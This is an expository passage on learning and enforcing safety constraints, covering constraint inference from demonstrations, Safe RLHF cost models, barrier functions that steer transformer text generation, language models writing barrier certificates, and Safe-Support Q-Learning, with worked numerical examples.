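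Suppose warehouse drivers always detour around a corridor that lies on the shortest route. Something in the corridor is probably unsafe, but the detour doesn't show what. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) divides the space into cells and looks for a set of unsafe cells that is consistent with all the evidence. Every cell that a safe demonstration crosses must be safe, and a route inferred to be unsafe must contain at least one unsafe cell. If a later driver crosses the first third of the corridor, the unsafe part must be in the rest.

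*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose that without a constraint, drivers would use the corridor on a share $q$ of their trips. If $n$ independent trips all avoid it, forbidding the corridor makes these demonstrations more likely by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-q)^n} .$$

If $q$ is 0.9, ten trips give a factor of ten billion. For a storeroom that drivers would have a reason to enter on only 1% of trips, ten trips that avoid it give a factor of 1.1, which is weak evidence but still favours forbidding the storeroom. If the engineers use likelihood alone, without a rule for when to stop, they will forbid everything the drivers never did.

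The strong evidence against the corridor doesn't show that it is dangerous either. The drivers may avoid it because they dislike the noise or because their manager asked them to keep out. The calculation depends on how often a driver with the assumed reward would go there, so any motive missing from the reward looks like a constraint.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* calls the problem of learning constraints from demonstrations "rather ill-posed", and uses demonstrations of many tasks to reduce excessive caution. If one task takes a driver through the storeroom, the method learns that driving there is permitted. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats the demonstrations as safe and everything else as unlabelled rather than unsafe. It warns that an earlier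 method can mark even demonstrated states as forbidden when the learner's behaviour overlaps with the expert's.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that, even with good data, the method learns the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. The original constraint covers only the failures themselves. Careful drivers never travel at 20 m/s within 25 m of an obstacle, so the learned constraint forbids this as well as the collision. This suits a filter in the same car, which needs the smaller safe set anyway. But a lorry with weaker brakes that relied on the car's constraint would start braking too late, like the car on the wet road.

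Constraint inference therefore relies on a reference again. If the demonstrators roll through stop signs, the learned constraint permits it. If none of them ever had to swerve onto a grass verge, the constraint may forbid the swerve. One improvement over a KL penalty is that a safe route can count as fully permitted even if the demonstrators took it only once.

### Learned costs for chatbots

For chatbots, the best-known learned constraint comes from Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. People compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the labels. The labels gave the cost a meaningful zero, which a reward model trained only on comparisons lacks. Harmful answers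 should have a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(a)] \le 0 .$$

In practice, the program subtracts $\lambda c(a)$ from the reward. It raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is too high and lowers it when there is room to spare. Safe RLHF also keeps a KL penalty, so for a given $\lambda$ the best policy is proportional to

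$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{(r(a) - \lambda c(a))/\beta} .$$

After three rounds of training, human evaluators judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B.

But the constraint applies to an average, and harmless answers can offset harmful ones because their costs are negative. In the earlier chatbot example with $\beta = 0.25$, the confident wrong answer had a 99% share. Suppose it costs 4 and each correct answer costs −1. Training raises $\lambda$ to about 0.3, which lowers the wrong answer's share to 20%, and stops there because

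$$0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 0 .$$

Later methods changed both the constraint and the training procedure. Rectified Policy Optimization (2024) applies the constraint to each prompt separately, so that an overcautious answer to one person can't make up for a harmful answer to another. A limit on each prompt's average would still allow the 20% in this example, because all three answers respond to the same question. The exponential factor splits into a part for reward and a part for cost, so Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization (2024) trains the model for one and then the other.

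These methods measure safety with a learned cost model, which can be wrong just as a learned reward can. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a negative cost, the constraint encourages that answer.

### A barrier for generated text

A control-theory filter can in principle steer a language model while it is writing. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. The paper models these updates as continuous motion, with depth in the network as time. The filter changes the first token's representation to steer the last token's, which a toxicity classifier scores.

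If $h_0$ is the toxicity score and $\gamma$ the highest acceptable score, the distance from the limit is $h = \gamma - h_0$. An earlier filter kept $h$ from falling below zero but allowed it to come arbitrarily close. The new one enforces a margin $\varepsilon$ with a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

$$V(h) = \log \frac{h}{h - \varepsilon} ,$$

which grows without limit as $h$ approaches $\varepsilon$. The filter makes $V$ shrink whenever $h$ is below a chosen target $h_c$. Singh and colleagues prove that

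$$h(t) \ge \min\{h(0),\, h_c\} > \varepsilon ,$$

so text that starts outside the margin stays outside it.

The proof assumes that the classifier is smooth, the filter acts continuously and can push as hard as needed, and the text doesn't start out moving too fast towards the limit. It also holds only while the push on the first token can still affect the last token's score. If the filter can't push hard enough, it may have no permitted action, like the car with another close behind it.

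The demonstration used a tiny transformer and no actual text. Its two tokens were each represented by a point on a circle. Its "toxicity classifier" was a fixed formula, one minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a direction defined as safe. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a token counted as safe if it was within 60 degrees of that direction.

Over 150 trials, neither filter let the score cross the limit. The median closest approach was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the old one, but the new filter pushed about 56 times as hard. The new filter breached its margin of 0.1 in 1.3% of trials, possibly because the simulation updated the filter in steps instead of continuously. With adversarial disturbances of strength 0.1, the score crossed the limit in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the old one.

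In this work, "safe" means that a classifier gives a low toxicity score, but a calm, polite explanation of how to poison someone might also score very low. Singh and colleagues show how to account for a known error when a smooth classifier replaces another classifier. If the two classifiers' scores differ by at most $\eta$, the guaranteed margin shrinks by $\eta$. Nobody has such a bound for the difference between a classifier's score and actual harm. Singh and colleagues make no claims about the safety of deployed language models.

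### Language models that write constraints

Language models can also help write the mathematics behind another machine's filter. *BarrierBench* (November 2025) uses them to propose, refine and validate barrier certificates, functions that prove a system can't get from its starting states to unsafe ones. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write these certificates as formulas that don't have to follow a fixed template.

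A formal check can catch a language model's mistakes here. For the braking car, a model might subtract only half the stopping distance and propose $h = d - v^2/4a$. The check would show that $h$ falls at the boundary even under full braking, and reject the formula. If a proposal passes, the proof is valid however the model produced it. But the check takes the list of unsafe states as given, so it can't detect an omission such as the car behind.

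Wang and colleagues consider barrier functions written by language models unreliable, so they have the model write the safe set instead. A passenger describes the ride they want, and the model turns the description into settings such as how far the car may stray from the centre of its lane. A separate calculation estimates the probability that the car will stay within that limit over a stretch of driving. The controller then limits how fast this probability may fall, much as a barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected probability never drops below the level the user chose.

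In simulations on icy roads with three language models, the car stayed within its limits in 94–100% of runs. When passengers wrongly said the road was dry, the system started with an average friction estimate of 0.82–0.90 but revised it to about 0.35 from measurements. The true value was between 0.3 and 0.4.

Measurements of the road cannot correct a wrong safe set in this way. If the language model allowed the car to stray 10 m from the centre of its lane, a car in a ditch might still count as safe. It is therefore easier to trust a language model to write a barrier function, which a formal check can reject, than to define harm, which a person has to check.

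Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model adjusts goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes while a certified controller acts within milliseconds. They treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance whose size is probably limited, so that control theory can bound the effect. This works better for small errors, such as a slightly wrong target speed, than for a missing constraint. They also report that more capable language models often have weaker formal guarantees, and consider the lack of stability proofs the field's main open problem.

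### Making the data the safe set

Some methods combine the two definitions by treating the region covered by the recordings as the safe set. If $p(x)$ is the density of recorded states around $x$ and $c$ is a minimum density, a simple density-based barrier function is

$$h(x) = \log p(x) - \log c .$$

The filter then keeps the machine where $h$ is at least zero, so it doesn't need labelled failures or an equation for the hazard. Unlike a penalty on unusual actions, it also accounts for where an action leads.

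*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) learns a barrier function of this general kind, together with a model of the dynamics, from high-dimensional observations such as camera images. According to the paper, its filter can't guarantee that the system stays among familiar states, because the learned set may not be control invariant.

Suppose the demonstrators in the braking car example always start braking about 26 m from the obstacle, and the density model fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m around that point. At 24 m and 20 m/s, the density is 61% of its peak, so a generous threshold would count the state as safe although the car is certain to crash. A car that started braking at 60 m would have slowed to 9 m/s at 40 m and could stop in another 5 m, but the filter might classify this state as unsafe because no demonstrator drove that slowly so far from the obstacle.

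Seo and colleagues' block experiment suggests that labelling failures is worth the effort, since the filter that learned only from successful runs failed more often than the combined one. The comparison isn't exact, because the two filters used different world models.

### Safe-Support Q-Learning

Safe-Support Q-Learning (Lim et al., April 2026) aims to learn a better policy without visiting unsafe states during training. It starts with a reference policy that stays in the safe set but doesn't have to perform well. This can be a hand-written controller with some randomness added, or a network trained on recordings that contain no unsafe states.

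If training never visits unsafe states, the values of actions that lead there are guesses, as in offline learning, and ordinary Q-learning relies on the highest value it finds. Lim and colleagues replace the highest value $Q$ with an average weighted by the reference:

$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \log \sum_{a} \tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda} .$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\lambda$ is the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference policy, and $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy with a small probability added to every action so that the divergence stays finite.

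In the earlier example with three actions, the two recorded actions were worth 1 each and the network guessed 5 for the third. Ordinary Q-learning would use the 5. If $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the third action a probability of 1%, the new formula with $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$\log(0.99\,e^{1} + 0.01\,e^{5}) \approx 1.43 ,$$

which is much closer to the truth. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it gives 3.85, so a weak penalty lets most of the error back in.

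Once the values are fixed, a second stage of training produces the final policy, which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. Lim and colleagues argue that the added probability doesn't affect safety, because the program collects its data with the original reference. That is true during training, but afterwards the final policy can still choose an action that the reference never takes. With $\lambda = 1$ and the mistaken guess of 5, it would choose the third action 36% of the time. If the estimate had stayed at zero, as it did for unsafe actions in one of the experiments, it would choose that action 0.4% of the time.

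Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small standard problems. In FrozenLake, the program has to cross a grid of 16 squares without falling into a hole. Starting from a mediocre reference, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning with the same reference. In CartPole, the program has to balance a pole on a moving cart. With references based on a hand-written controller, the method learned stably, and at the highest scores it tilted the pole less than the comparison methods did.

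It did much worse when it had to learn continuous actions from fixed recordings. The pole stayed at safe angles, but the policy was too cautious to score well. Lim and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate copy of the behaviour in the recordings. They also acknowledge that such a copy doesn't strictly guarantee safety, even if every recording is safe.

The method can improve on a safe but mediocre controller without learning from accidents, but somebody has to ensure that the reference and the recordings never leave the safe set. If the recordings contain unsafe states, the formula treats the actions that led there like any others. CartPole doesn't define any state as unsafe, so Lim and colleagues had to set their own limit, a tilt of 9 degrees.
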